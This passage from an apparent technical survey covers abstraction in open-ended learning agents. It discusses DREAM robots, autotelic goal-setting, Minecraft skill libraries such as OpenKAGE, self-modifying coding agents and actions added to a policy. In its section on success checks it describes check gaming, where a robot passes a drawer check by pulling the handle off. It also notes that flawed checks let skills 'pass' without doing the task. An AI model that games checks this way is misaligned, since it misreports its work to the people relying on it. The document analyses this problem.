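Ready-made movements helped on familiar tasks but seem to have hurt performance on new ones, even though Astra could reject them. The two versions with Astra also handled their history differently, so the policy may not explain the whole difference.

### Why an agent needs abstraction

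In *On the necessity of abstraction*, Konidaris (2019) argues that a general agent needs rich sensors and motors to be capable of many tasks, but that many of those tasks are feasible only in the right simplified form. He uses chess as an example. AlphaZero, a program that mastered the game by playing against itself, received the board as an 8 × 8 grid and chose among legal moves. Its designers had already removed the lighting, the angle of view and the size and exact shade of the pieces. A robot's camera captures all of these details, and its arm has no single action for moving a pawn to e4. Konidaris concludes that learning chess is computationally feasible for the robot only if it builds a representation like AlphaZero's.

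*The Value of Abstraction* (2019) makes a similar argument from the limits on every agent's memory, time and data. Neither argument requires the abstraction to be a separate, explicit set of states and actions. Konidaris himself thinks deep networks probably succeed partly because their layers turn raw input into a more useful form. The two sides can therefore agree that abstraction is necessary but disagree about whether a designer should make the agent build it explicitly.

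Building an interface explicitly can also go wrong. Konidaris cites evidence that badly chosen skills slow learning, and a proof that choosing the best ones is computationally intractable in general, even in a very simple setting. If an agent chooses its states first, there may be no skill that can move it between them. For example, the table-clearing robot might distinguish wet glasses from dry ones but have no way to dry a glass.

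### The three loops of DREAM

DREAM, the robotics project behind the 2020 definition of open-ended learning, makes the agent build its states and actions explicitly. Doncieux and colleagues describe the robot's behaviour as three loops that run at different speeds:

- In the operational loop, the robot carries out a policy it already has.
- In the learning loop, which is slower, it looks for a new policy using its existing states and actions.
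- In the redescription loop, the slowest, it builds new states and actions.

For example, to leave full glasses on the table, the table-clearing robot has to detect whether a glass is full, but its 189 states don't include that distinction. The redescription loop has to create it from the camera image, and the learning loop can then find a policy that uses it.

In the 2018 framework, representational redescription means turning existing representations into states and actions that suit a particular task, domain and learning method. The process starts from all the sensor values and motor commands. Each higher-level action combines a policy that uses lower-level actions with a test of whether the goal has been reached and a time limit. For example, "put the glass in the rack" could be an action at one level and a step in "clear the table" at the next.

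Doncieux and colleagues list eight challenges for such a system:

1. Interpreting reward: finding states that explain why a reward arrived.
2. Acquiring skills: building actions that can move the robot between those states.
3. Learning states, actions and policy together, since each depends on the others.
4. Coping with sparse reward, especially at the start, when the robot may never earn any.
5. Noticing from the rewards alone that the task has changed.
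6. Deciding what to learn next, and whether to continue with a task whose reward has stopped.
7. Finding which of its stored states, actions and policies are relevant to a new task.
8. Transferring that knowledge so that it does not have to learn from scratch.

To overcome the fourth challenge, DREAM starts with some hand-made representations, such as a pushing movement, and uses them to collect data that random movements would rarely provide. The robot can later build new representations from its raw signals and stop using the original ones, an approach Doncieux and colleagues call "asymptotically end-to-end". In the usual options framework, by contrast, every skill depends on the states and actions the designer supplied at the start.

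### What the DREAM robots did

One experiment tested learned states with a simulated arm that had to touch a button at a random place on a table, using a 224 × 224-pixel camera image. The arm earned 1 for touching the button and −1 if its gripper left the camera's view. A network turned each image into a short list of numbers, split into two parts. The experimenters trained one part to reconstruct the image and predict the reward, so that it would capture the button's position. They trained the other to identify which action had led from one image to the next, so that it would capture the arm's position.

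After three million steps, an agent that used these numbers as its states earned an average of 4.90 per episode. The average was 4.92 for an agent that knew the true positions, 4.78 for one that used raw pixels, and 2.17 for one that used random features. The gap between learned states and raw pixels is smaller than the standard error of either result, so the experiment shows that a robot can learn good states for this task but does not show that it needs them.

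In other experiments, two real robots, Baxter and PR2, learned which parts of a scene they could move. Each robot divided its 3D view into small patches, pushed one, checked whether anything had changed, and used the result to train a classifier. The map of movable patches began to make sense after about 50 pushes. Given separate ready-made movements for pushing, lifting and pressing buttons, a robot could also map where each was likely to work.

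The clearest gains came from learning actions. In simulation, a search program looked for ways to throw a ball to as many different places as possible, favoring throws that needed little torque. It found about 14,500 throws, compared with about 1,100 from the same number of random attempts. It also found about 15,500 ways to move a joystick into different positions, compared with 34 from random attempts.

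Movements that work in simulation may miss on a real robot. To correct a miss, the robot used similar stored movements to estimate how a small adjustment would change the result. Only 8 of 50 trials on the real Baxter needed a correction, and one was enough each time. In a test with a large artificial mismatch between two simulations, up to four corrections were enough in 89% of throwing cases but only 31% of joystick cases.

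Doncieux and colleagues then trained a neural network on the stored throws to generate new ones for any chosen target. If an obstacle blocked an underhand throw, the robot could try others until it found one that worked, such as an overhand throw, which made it more likely to hit targets behind obstacles. In a separate simulation, an arm was faster at learning to strike an object when it used knowledge extracted from both a pushing policy and a throwing policy than when it started from scratch or from either policy alone.

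These results support individual parts of DREAM rather than the whole. The experimenters decided that the ball's landing point and the joystick's angle mattered, but a robot facing unknown tasks would have to discover this itself. They also had not built the component that decides when each process should run. No robot in these experiments went through all three loops on a series of tasks that its designers did not know.

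### Agents that invent their own interface

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) support both choices in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*. They argue that language and software can each represent any computable task, so an assistant that chats and uses websites has an interface general enough for a very wide range of work. But they also expect an open-ended learner to keep improving its interface by inventing tools, which could be programs or hardware, and perhaps passing them on to other agents.

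A software agent can readily combine a fixed interface with new ones for each task. The keyboard and the programming language stay the same, while the agent writes a script that replaces 500 clicks with one command. It can then use that command like any other action, and still click where the script doesn't work. This is harder for a robot, because a fixed set of motor commands can't produce a new gripper unless the robot can build and attach one. Jiang and colleagues present inventing interfaces as an open problem and don't test it.

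### Where the changing spaces go

A general interface saves the designer from redefining the inputs and outputs for every task, but it leaves much of the problem to the agent. When a software agent opens an unfamiliar program, the screen and mouse are the same as before, but a click in the top left corner now does something different. The agent has to work out which actions the new program offers, just as if it had been given a new list of actions.

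Designers still handle part of the difference between robot interfaces by hand. ScaleVLA uses separate input and output networks for each type of robot body and pads their data to a common format. π0.7 needs a label in its prompt that specifies whether to produce joint or gripper commands. *τ0-VLA* (2026) notes that policies for several kinds of robot still have to reconcile different control interfaces. It cites attempts to do this with one physically meaningful set of actions or with slots that have the same meaning on every robot.

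General-purpose models may need less of this work. Zhou and colleagues could give Astra depth maps or touch readings as optional extra inputs, and it used touch to correct its movements. But someone still had to connect the touch sensor, and no internal representation can make up for a missing sensor or motor.

### What should decide the choice

The cost of a trial matters most when the agent has to learn by its own attempts. A simulated arm can afford millions of clumsy movements, but a robot that handles real glasses can't, so a small set of reliable skills is worth more to it. Computing costs count too. On a set of two-armed tasks, the Galbot Team used about 23 million tokens per attempt when Astra controlled every movement, and about 12 million when a learned policy proposed most of them. (Tokens are the small units of text and image data that a model processes.)

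Existing data can reverse this preference. If a model was pretrained on camera images of kitchens, ten demonstrations may be enough, and building special states by hand saves little. A robot with an unusual sensor may have no such model to start from, so the case for learned or hand-made states is stronger, at least until the robot has collected its own data.

The more the tasks vary, the stronger the case for a general interface. The table-clearing robot's 189 states and five actions are enough if it will only ever move the same four items. If its owner asks for something different every week, those states will soon lack something important, as with the full glasses.

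Explicit states are easier to inspect. Konidaris describes a robot that learned it could open a cupboard only when it was in front of the cupboard with its arms folded away and the door was closed. A person can read these conditions and check whether one is missing. In a large network, the same information may be spread over many internal values. The written instructions and predicted pictures in π0.7 are readable, but they may not include everything that affects the robot's movements.

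For most new systems in late 2026, it is better to start with a pretrained model with a general interface and add special skills where tests show that the model is too slow or imprecise. Adding a learned policy raised Astra's success from 26% to 48% on the two-armed tasks but lowered it on the unfamiliar kitchen tasks, so designers should test each added skill on tasks it was not made for.

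## How an agent sets its own tasks and turns solved ones into new actions

A designer who doesn't know the tasks can't write all the skills in advance, so an open-ended learner has to develop some itself, often when nobody has given it a task. Suppose the table-clearing robot is alone in the kitchen overnight. It proposes a few goals, such as opening a drawer or standing a mug upright, and chooses one. It practises, checks whether it has succeeded, and stores the behaviour that worked. The next time it needs something from the drawer, it runs this behaviour as a single action. It can now propose goals that build on this skill, such as fetching a cloth from the drawer, and repeat the process. Researchers call agents that set and pursue their own goals autotelic.

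### Where the goals come from

The simplest robot that sets its own goals picks them at random from a space its designer defined, so it never picks a goal outside that space.

Researchers tried to overcome this limit by generating tasks automatically. POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, 2019) evolves a population of environments together with the agents that must cope with them. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) describes POET as highly influential, but says it needs a great deal of computing power and has no clear way to apply what the agents have learned to new tasks. XLand (2021) trained agents on a large set of generated games in simulated 3D worlds, and that work continued with the agent AdA. OMNI-EPIC (2025) uses a language model to choose tasks that the agent can nearly do and that people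 would find interesting, and to write the environments as code. It needs a simulator in which a program can create new environments, so it can't generate tasks for a physical setting such as a real kitchen.

Many later systems keep the environment fixed and use a language model to propose goals within it. The model has learned from what people write about kitchens and games, so it can suggest goals that no designer listed. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) objects that in the older methods an engineered signal or generator still defines what counts as progress. Using a language model only moves this problem to the model's training, where its preferences come from. A designer also can't assume that the model will choose goals as a curious person would. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared several models with people in a simple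 controlled experiment and found that their choices differed.

### Choosing what to practise

An agent with several goals can use intrinsic motivation to choose among them. One form, a novelty reward, encourages the agent to reach situations it has rarely been in. In a common version, the reward for the nth visit to a situation is 1/√n, so it falls from 1 on the first visit to 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. This reward gets the robot to try every drawer, but it fades whether or not the robot has learned to open any of them. It can also keep an agent watching a television that shows static, because the random images keep counting as new situations.

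Learning progress rewards a change in ability instead. For a goal g, a simple measure is

LP(g) = | success rate in recent attempts − success rate in earlier attempts |.

Suppose the robot has three goals and divides its practice in proportion to LP (the numbers are invented).

| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | LP | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 50% | 70% | 0.20 | 95% |
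| Stand the mug upright | 95% | 96% | 0.01 | 5% |
| Fold the tablecloth | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The robot practises opening the drawer because it has almost nothing left to learn about the mug and is learning nothing from its attempts at the tablecloth. Once it opens the drawer nearly every time, LP for that goal falls towards zero and the robot moves on. The vertical bars in the formula make a loss count as much as a gain, so if its success rate with the drawer later drops from 70% to 50%, the robot returns to it.

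Under this rule alone, the robot would never try the tablecloth again, even after learning to grip cloth. A common remedy is to reserve some practice for goals picked at random. Reserving a tenth changes the shares to 89%, 8% and 3%.

Success rates from a few attempts are also noisy. If the robot compares its last 20 attempts at the drawer with the 20 before, the measured difference has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, nearly as large as the real gain of 20. With 100 attempts in each group, the error is still about 7 points, far larger than the one-point gain with the mug. The robot may therefore choose goals whose success rates rose only by chance. It also can't measure every goal when there are many, since 40 attempts at each of 10,000 goals would take 400,000 attempts. *MAGELLAN* (2025) addresses large goal spaces by having language-model agents predict their own learning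 progress.

An agent may also be close to reaching a goal even when its success rate is 0%. Pantè and colleagues trained teams of agents on battles in the video game StarCraft. One team had lost every match, but a recording showed that it had gained a clear advantage in numbers before losing to a single remaining enemy. No rule based on the win rate could have detected this progress. In their method, a model that can process video uses such recordings to choose the next training task. The model chose to continue with the same task, and the win rate rose to about 80%. In their experiments, this method produced better sequences of tasks than numerical scores did, or than the same model did without the videos. However, the model could choose only from a fixed list of valid battles, so it didn't invent any tasks.

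Learning progress doesn't prevent trivial goals either. A robot could learn to slide a plate one centimetre, then two, then three, and record progress each time without becoming more useful to its owner. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenKAGE*, ran into a similar problem when they rebuilt Echo, an earlier Minecraft agent that invents each task by analogy with one it has completed. Echo got stuck in loops, replacing one material with another of the same grade, until they added a rule that each new task must go beyond the last. The rule worked because Minecraft's materials, unlike household chores, have an obvious order, from wood up to diamond.

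### Practice needs a check

A robot can practise by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the goal it has set. A language-model agent usually writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and rewrites the program. Either way, the agent needs to check whether it has succeeded. If the check is wrong, the agent can store a behaviour that doesn't work and keep using it. For example, if a robot counts a drawer as open when the handle is 20 centimetres further out than before, it can pass the check by pulling the handle off. It will then record a high success rate for opening the drawer, but every later task that needs something from the drawer will fail.

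Some success checks don't test whether the agent did the task. OpenKAGE counts a stored skill as successful whenever its program returns without an error, so a program for building a shelter could pass without building one. Even when an agent does complete a task, it may misunderstand why it succeeded. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), which studies a language model in unfamiliar games, points out that completing a level doesn't show that the agent has found the right rule for the levels that follow.

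In *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), one language model session writes and runs a skill, which is a folder of instructions, scripts and reference material for a professional task. A second session writes its own tests using the task, the input files and the output, without access to the skill or the first session's reasoning. When a test fails, the second session sends back a diagnosis and the first revises the skill. Once all these tests pass, the system reruns the skill in a fresh environment and applies the benchmark's hidden test, which returns only "pass" or "fail". A fail means that the second session's tests were too easy, so it has to write harder ones. The system can use the hidden test up to five times per task.

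On 85 tasks from the SkillsBench benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 30.6% without skills. Skills written in a single pass raised this only to 32.0%, while skills written by people raised it to 53.5% and CoEvoSkills raised it to 71.1%. Most of the gain from CoEvoSkills therefore comes from its repeated checks. But the same hidden test guides the revisions and later grades the result on the same task. The skills written by people did not go through these rounds of revision, and an agent that sets its own tasks would have no hidden test.

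*MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a second system, which relies on tests that the agent writes itself and on errors that appear when the skill runs. On 75 SkillsBench tasks, using a different model, GPT-5.5, the agent's own skills raised accuracy from 47.0% to 53.4%, while human-written skills raised it to 59.7%. On the subset of tasks that the agent's own skills successfully covered, however, they did better than the human-written ones, by 85.2% to 81.2%.

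### A drawer as a single action

Once a behaviour passes its check, the agent has to store it in a form it can call later. In reinforcement learning this form is the option, which Sutton and colleagues define as a set of starting states, a policy and a rule for stopping. The robot can start the drawer option when its gripper is empty and a closed drawer is within reach, and the option stops when the drawer is open or after ten seconds.

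The option takes many steps, but the learning algorithm can treat it as one choice. Suppose the robot starts option o in state s, and the option runs for k steps, earns rewards r₁ to r_k and ends in state s′. The estimated value Q(s, o) then moves towards

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1) r_k + γ^k max Q(s′, o′),

where γ is the discount per step and the maximum is over the options available in s′. If the drawer takes five steps to open, the only reward is 1 on the last step and γ is 0.9, the reward adds 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. The value of whatever the robot does next counts for 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 of its full amount. A slow skill therefore looks worse than a fast one with the same result, as it should.

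Language-model agents store skills as code. This practice began with Voyager, a Minecraft agent that Wang, Xie and colleagues introduced in 2023. Voyager's automatic curriculum proposes the next task. The language model then writes a program for the task, runs it in the game and revises it using errors and other feedback. When a separate check by the model shows that the task is complete, Voyager saves the program in a library with a description. For a later task, Voyager finds the programs with the most similar descriptions and gives them to the model, which can call them in a new program.

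A program of this kind is close to an option. Its policy is code, and it stops when the code returns or fails with an error. Its starting conditions are often looser than an option's. In OpenKAGE they are an optional note attached to the code, so the model may call a smelting skill when there is no furnace. Voyager started with routines supplied by its designers rather than with single movements. One of these routines, `mineBlock`, finds, digs up and collects blocks up to 32 blocks away.

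*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes skill libraries as one of several places where an agent can now accumulate abilities outside its model's parameters. Storing skills separately removes the usual cause of catastrophic forgetting, since saving one skill's file doesn't alter another's. A change in the agent's available actions can still break a stored skill, and the agent then has to retrain or rewrite it.

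A skill file can also help a model that didn't write it. Zhang and colleagues gave six other models the CoEvoSkills folders that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, and all six improved by 35 to 44 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 10.4% to 54.5%, and Mistral Large 3 from 4.9% to 43.1%. GPT-5.2 reached 65.0% with these skills, slightly less than the 69.8% it reached with skills it had developed itself. Because the tasks were the same ones for which Opus had developed the skills, these results show that a weaker model can follow a good procedure written by a stronger one, but not that either could use it for a different task.

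### Thirty days in Minecraft

In OpenKAGE, agents carry out every step themselves, from setting goals to reusing skills, without an assigned task. Three agents play in separate copies of the same Minecraft world for 30 game days. Each morning, an agent sets itself a goal for the day. It acts by writing short programs that let it walk, dig or place a block, and it receives the results as text. The programming interface includes none of Voyager's ready-made mining or smelting routines, so the agents have to write their own.

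At dawn the game pauses and each agent reviews its record of the day. It writes private notes about places and events, general lessons that should hold for any player, and skills based on programs that worked. The other agents can call a new skill the next morning. Every two days, a separate process merges the general lessons, combining different wordings of the same rule into one entry. If two lessons conflict, it first checks whether they apply under different conditions. For example, a method might work by day and fail at night.

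The hardest milestones any agent reached were obtaining obsidian and entering the Nether, a separate underground dimension. An agent needs a diamond pickaxe and an iron bucket for this. It must pour water on lava to make the obsidian, then build a portal from it and light it. The table shows results with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for 30 agents per method (ten runs of three).

| Method | Deaths per agent | Agents with diamond tools | Agents with obsidian | Agents that entered the Nether |
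|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenKAGE | 16.2 | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| Same agent without memory or skills | 27.9 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Echo | 73.6 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Voyager | 228.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The fairest comparison is with the second row, because those agents used the same model and actions. With three other models, too, some OpenKAGE agents obtained obsidian and none without memory or skills did. But with two of these models, fewer OpenKAGE agents than control agents reached diamond tools (13 versus 29, and 10 versus 15). Stored knowledge seems to help a few agents get very far without reliably helping the typical agent.

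The result for Voyager is weak evidence of how well the original system works, because Yuan and colleagues removed its ready-made routines so that all methods started from the same actions. Voyager then often failed its first built-in task. All the runs also took place in one Minecraft world.

The agents had no assigned task and decided what to do each day, but they had plenty of hints about what progress in Minecraft looks like. Every agent's instructions include three long-term directions: survive, explore and build. The software also supplies crafting recipes and lists of what each block yields, and each observation includes the agent's progress through the game's own achievements.

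Yuan and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Without sharing, two of 30 agents obtained obsidian and one entered the Nether. Without the private notes, no agent did either, although these agents died least often, an average of 11.6 times each. When the system shared the lessons word for word instead of merging them, no agent obtained obsidian. Two agents in that version had the complete procedure for pouring the water, followed it for days and still failed. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that these counts are too small to establish which parts matter. The full system also processed about 4.2 times as much text as the version without the memory and skills.

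One group's knowledge was of some use to another. A new group running on the weaker model GLM-5.3-Flash received the merged lessons and the skills that a DeepSeek group had built up in 30 days, but not the private notes. The new group's agents died 19.7 times each on average, compared with 25.7 for agents that started with nothing, and seven of nine found diamonds, compared with three of nine. There were only three runs per group, but the direction of the difference agrees with the CoEvoSkills results.

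### When the library fills up

By day 30, the three agents in an OpenKAGE group shared an average of 132.5 skills, and the number was still growing almost linearly. The ten groups had about 1,325 skills in total, but the agents called only 462 different ones, which suggests that most of the library was never used.

Some unused skills will be duplicates. OpenKAGE rejects a new skill if its name is already taken, but if only its purpose is similar, the system only shows the author possible matches. Duplicates enlarge the library without giving the agent new abilities. They also spread the calls for one job over several skills, so the agent learns little about how reliable each one is.

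A stale skill is one that no longer fits its surroundings, for example because new furniture blocks the drawer. The usual sign is a run of errors in a skill that used to work. Every night, each OpenKAGE agent sees its own skills' successes, failures and error messages, and may rewrite or withdraw a skill. Agents using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash revised skills 232 times and withdrew them 50 times. In the 151 cases where a revised skill was called again, the share of calls that failed dropped from 31.3% to 7.3%. Part of this drop would have happened anyway, since agents tend to revise skills after an unlucky run. The failure rate also rose after 29 of the revisions. Because only error messages count as failures, this process can't detect skills that run without errors but do the wrong thing, or that work but are unsafe.

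The most direct way to find out whether a skill helps is to remove it. If V(B) is the agent's score with library B, the contribution of skill s is

Δ(s) = V(B) − V(B without s).

In *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this test to an agent that answers questions about long conversations. The agent kept a new skill if the agent's overall score went up, and had accepted one for recording people's favourite activities after a gain of 0.006. The removal test showed that this skill contributed −0.005, effectively zero, while an older skill for inserting facts into memory contributed 0.084. Without one particular partner skill, the older skill contributed only 0.018. With 314 questions, the test could measure a contribution to within about 0.04, so the agent had been accepting and rejecting skills based on differences far too small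 to trust.

The removal test can undervalue duplicate skills. Suppose two skills both open the drawer, and either one raises the score by 0.10. Removing one changes nothing because the other still opens the drawer, so both have Δ = 0. An agent that deleted every skill with Δ = 0 at the same time would lose the ability to open drawers. Zhao and colleagues therefore also use the Shapley value, which averages a skill's contribution over all combinations of the other skills. In this example, each drawer skill adds 0.10 when the other is missing and 0 when it is present, so its Shapley value is 0.05.

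A skill's value can also depend on the tasks the agent faces. When Zhao and colleagues moved the same library to questions that require combining facts from several documents, the contribution of the fact-inserting skill fell from 0.084 to −0.035. The second figure is within the margin of error, so the skill may not have become harmful, but its earlier benefit did not clearly carry over.

### One tool among 240

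Even a library of good skills can make an agent worse if the agent has to choose from all of them each time. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization*, measured this with short chains of tool calls, such as looking up an exchange rate and then calculating with it. They kept the tasks the same and added irrelevant tools to the list given to the model. When Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, had to choose from the full list, its accuracy fell from 44.6% with 30 tools to 34.5% with 240.

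Their remedy is to learn from earlier answers which tools each kind of task needs. After the model has answered a request, the system deletes one tool's output from the record and calculates how much less likely the same answer becomes. For example, if the average log-probability per token of the answer is −0.2 with the calculator's output and −1.4 without it, the calculator scores 1.2. The system averages these scores over many requests of the same kind and keeps the tools with the highest averages. Pruning to about seven tools improved accuracy greatly, but accuracy still fell from 60.7% with a registry of 30 tools to 53.8% with 240.

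The scores measure how much the model relied on a tool, not whether its answer was right. Zhang and colleagues found that right and wrong answers often led to similar rankings, though less reliably with some models. The added tools were also artificial, and the models had at most 14 billion parameters and ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. In a separate test with 15 tools, pruning improved accuracy by 3.8 to 25.0 percentage points depending on the model, so a leading model of late 2026 could lose much less accuracy from extra tools.

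OpenKAGE deals with the same problem by making every skill callable but listing only some of them. The model sees the names and inputs of the 20 skills with the best records, plus any whose description matches its current goal. A new skill has no record yet, so agents will find it only if its description matches their goal. When retrieval fails, an agent rewrites a program already in the library, or a working skill goes unused for weeks. OpenKAGE instructs the author of an unused skill to make its description more specific, for example by writing "when smelting iron ore" instead of "mining".

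### Agents that rewrite their own code

The agents described so far add to a library, but the program that runs the loop stays the same. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which would rewrite any part of its own code once it had proved that the change would increase its expected reward. Useful proofs of this kind were far too hard to find, so the *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with a test.

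The system keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round, it picks some of them as parents, and each parent modifies a copy of its own code, including its tools. The system then tests the new agents on coding tasks. Because the archive keeps many different agents instead of only the current best, a change that helps little at first can still lead to a better agent several generations later. Self-modification is itself a coding task, so agents that score higher should also be better at modifying themselves. This argument is weaker for agents that do other kinds of tasks, such as clearing tables.

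The Darwin Gödel Machine generates new tools and new agents, but it doesn't set its own goals. The experimenters choose the coding tests, and the agents can't edit the process that maintains the archive and picks the parents.

Later systems changed different parts of this design. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a software problem. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that produces the modifications.

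### Has the model already read about the game?

OpenKAGE's agents start with empty libraries, but their language models already contain knowledge from training. Minecraft has been popular for more than a decade, and players have described every step needed to get obsidian in guides and forums. If a model learned the steps from those guides, an agent that appears to discover them may only be recalling them. Doncieux and colleagues (2020) define open-ended learning as a problem in which the designer knows neither the task nor the domain. The designers of a Minecraft agent know the domain, and their model was probably trained on instructions for most of the tasks.

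The control agents provide some evidence of this. Although they had no skills and kept their tools and buildings but no memories from one day to the next, 16 of 30 obtained diamond tools. Much of that ability must have come from the model and the recipes in the software. But both groups used the same model, so prior knowledge can't easily explain why OpenKAGE's agents got further. The comparison is therefore reasonable evidence that storing experience helps, but it does little to show that the agents could manage in a world nobody has written about.

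Knowing about a game isn't enough to play it. *FlashAdventure* (2025) tested two models on adventure games and asked them about particular situations in the games. GPT-4o's answers to three of ten questions showed prior knowledge or invented details. In one case, it knew something specific about the game but failed to carry out the relevant action when playing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no sign of prior knowledge and played better.

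Prior knowledge, such as having read about dishwashers, makes a household robot more useful to its owner. That knowledge becomes a problem when someone uses an agent's success in a familiar game to predict how it will cope with something unfamiliar, such as a newly developed machine.

Games with new rules test this better. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) uses text games with hidden rules that appear in no existing game, and some of these rules are designed to contradict common sense. In one game, the player has to find out which actions lead to a promotion, and expectations about real workplaces don't help. The visible situation changes between episodes while the hidden rule stays the same, so remembering earlier moves isn't enough. But the agents receive a goal and a list of actions, so the benchmark doesn't test whether they can set their own tasks.

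The ARC-AGI-3 games used in *Guessing Without Momentum* come closer, because the agent isn't told the rules or the goal in advance and has to work out what its actions do and what completes a level. A designer has still decided what completes each level, though. OpenKAGE's agents had more freedom to set their own goals, but in a game whose goals people had already written about at length.

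## Adapting a policy when actions are added or removed

A stored skill is useful only if the agent's policy can choose it. The language-model agents in Minecraft could choose a skill by reading its name and description. Many other agents use a neural network with one output for each action, so the network has no output for an action added later. Someone has to change the network, and the agent then has to learn when the new action is worth taking.

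### A network with five outputs

Suppose the table-clearing robot has a network with five outputs, one for each of its four grasps and one for putting the held item in the rack. Each output estimates the total reward the robot can expect if it takes that action next, and the robot normally takes the action with the highest estimate. Its owner then fits a suction cup, which adds a sixth action. If nobody changes the network, the robot clears the table as before and never learns that suction breaks fewer plates.

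An engineer can add a sixth output for the suction cup. If the last hidden layer has 64 units, the new output needs 64 new weights and a bias, and their starting values matter. Q-learning, a standard method, updates each action's estimated value just like the value of the drawer skill, using the reward and the highest estimate in the next state. Suppose the untrained output gives 3 in a state where no old action is worth more than 1. With a discount of 0.9 and no reward, the state before it gets a target of 2.7, and the error spreads to earlier states. *Incremental Reinforcement Learning with Dual-Adaptive ϵ-Greedy Exploration* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) therefore starts new outputs at low values. But a robot that always takes the action with the highest estimate then won't use the suction cup.

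The usual way to get an agent to try a newly added action is to have it choose a random action with a small probability ε. If ε is 0.1 and there are 18 actions, it tries the new one at random about once in 180 steps. Most of its random choices go to old actions whose effects it already knows.

### Trying the new action first

Ding and colleagues add two networks to direct this exploration. One estimates how often the agent has taken each action in the current state, and when the agent explores, it picks the action it has taken least often. A new action starts with a frequency near zero, so the agent tries it early, and the preference fades as the agent uses it more. The other network sets the probability of exploring, which is higher in states where the agent's value estimates are still unreliable. The robot would therefore explore most in states where the suction cup has made its value estimates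 unreliable.

The method, called DAE, was tested in an artificial world that grows from one dimension to ten. Each dimension has the value 0, 1 or 2, and the agent can raise or lower one dimension at a time or do nothing, so the number of state-action pairs rises from 9 to about 1.24 million. DAE needed 76% fewer training steps than retraining from scratch at every stage, and 74% fewer than an agent that kept its knowledge but used ordinary random exploration. A curiosity method that gives a bonus for unfamiliar states barely got past the sixth stage. It gives the bonus only after the agent has reached such a state, so it doesn't directly encourage the new action that leads there.

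In a second test, on 14 Atari games, the agent began with six actions and received four more after every 50 million frames, up to 18. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and a human player is 1. When actions arrived in stages, Rainbow, a widely used learning method, reached an average final score of 3.23, and adding DAE raised this to 6.11. Rainbow alone reached 5.02 when it had all 18 actions from the start. Some of DAE's gain probably comes from better exploration in general, because 6.11 is higher than even that score. The paper doesn't include a run of DAE with all 18 actions from the start, which would have helped to separate this effect from better adaptation to new actions.

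de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo (2026), in *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces*, present a simpler method, MORPHIN, for agents that keep their estimates in a table. MORPHIN adds a row of zeros for the new action and restarts exploration with completely random behaviour, but keeps the old estimates. It also learns faster from surprising results. In a 9 × 9 grid, the agent received a "jump" action after 300 of 400 episodes and used it to find a better path. An ordinary Q-learning agent, which had almost stopped exploring by then, kept to its old route. The comparison shows that it helps to explore again, but not whether the adjustable learning rate contributes anything. Restarting with random behaviour would also be expensive for a robot that handles real glasses.

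MORPHIN detects other changes with a statistical test of its rewards, but this test can fail. In a traffic-light simulation, it detected heavier traffic and then received more aggressive signal phases as new actions. It missed a later drop in traffic because the new rewards fell within the range of earlier ones.

Sometimes a designer restricts the agent's actions at first because a small set is easier to explore. *Growing Action Spaces* (2019) does this, then carries data and value estimates over to larger sets. This requires the designer to know the full set in advance.

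### Hidden structure behind the actions

DAE and MORPHIN treat the suction cup as unrelated to the grasps, so the robot has to learn the cup's value from scratch. In *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set*, Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues try to reuse what the agent knows about similar actions. Their motivation was partly commercial. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) lists changing catalogues among the practical problems of recommender systems, since shops change their offers and film services add new titles.

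Their model, the lifelong MDP, keeps the states and rewards the same while the action set starts empty and grows. Before each episode, there is some chance that a batch of new actions is added, and actions are never removed. Each action corresponds to a point e in a hidden space of possible actions. For a robot on wheels, this point might be the distance it moves east and north, and for a tutorial video it might be the topic, length and difficulty. The agent sees only labels such as "action 17", not the points.

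New actions could in principle do anything, and then past experience would be of little use. Chandak and colleagues therefore assume that actions with nearby points have similar effects. For every state s and any two actions with points e₁ and e₂,

‖P(· | s, e₁) − P(· | s, e₂)‖₁ ≤ ρ ‖e₁ − e₂‖₁.

The left side sums the differences in probability over all possible next states, and the right side is the distance between the points times a constant ρ. If ρ is 0.5 and the points are 0.2 apart, the differences can add up to at most 0.1. For example, one grasp might succeed 90% of the time and the other 85%, a difference of 0.05 for success and 0.05 for failure.

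The policy has two parts. The first, β, takes the state and outputs an action embedding, which is a point in a learned version of the hidden space. The second, φ̂, converts this point into a probability for each available action. Only φ̂ has weights for particular actions, so the size of β doesn't depend on the number of actions.

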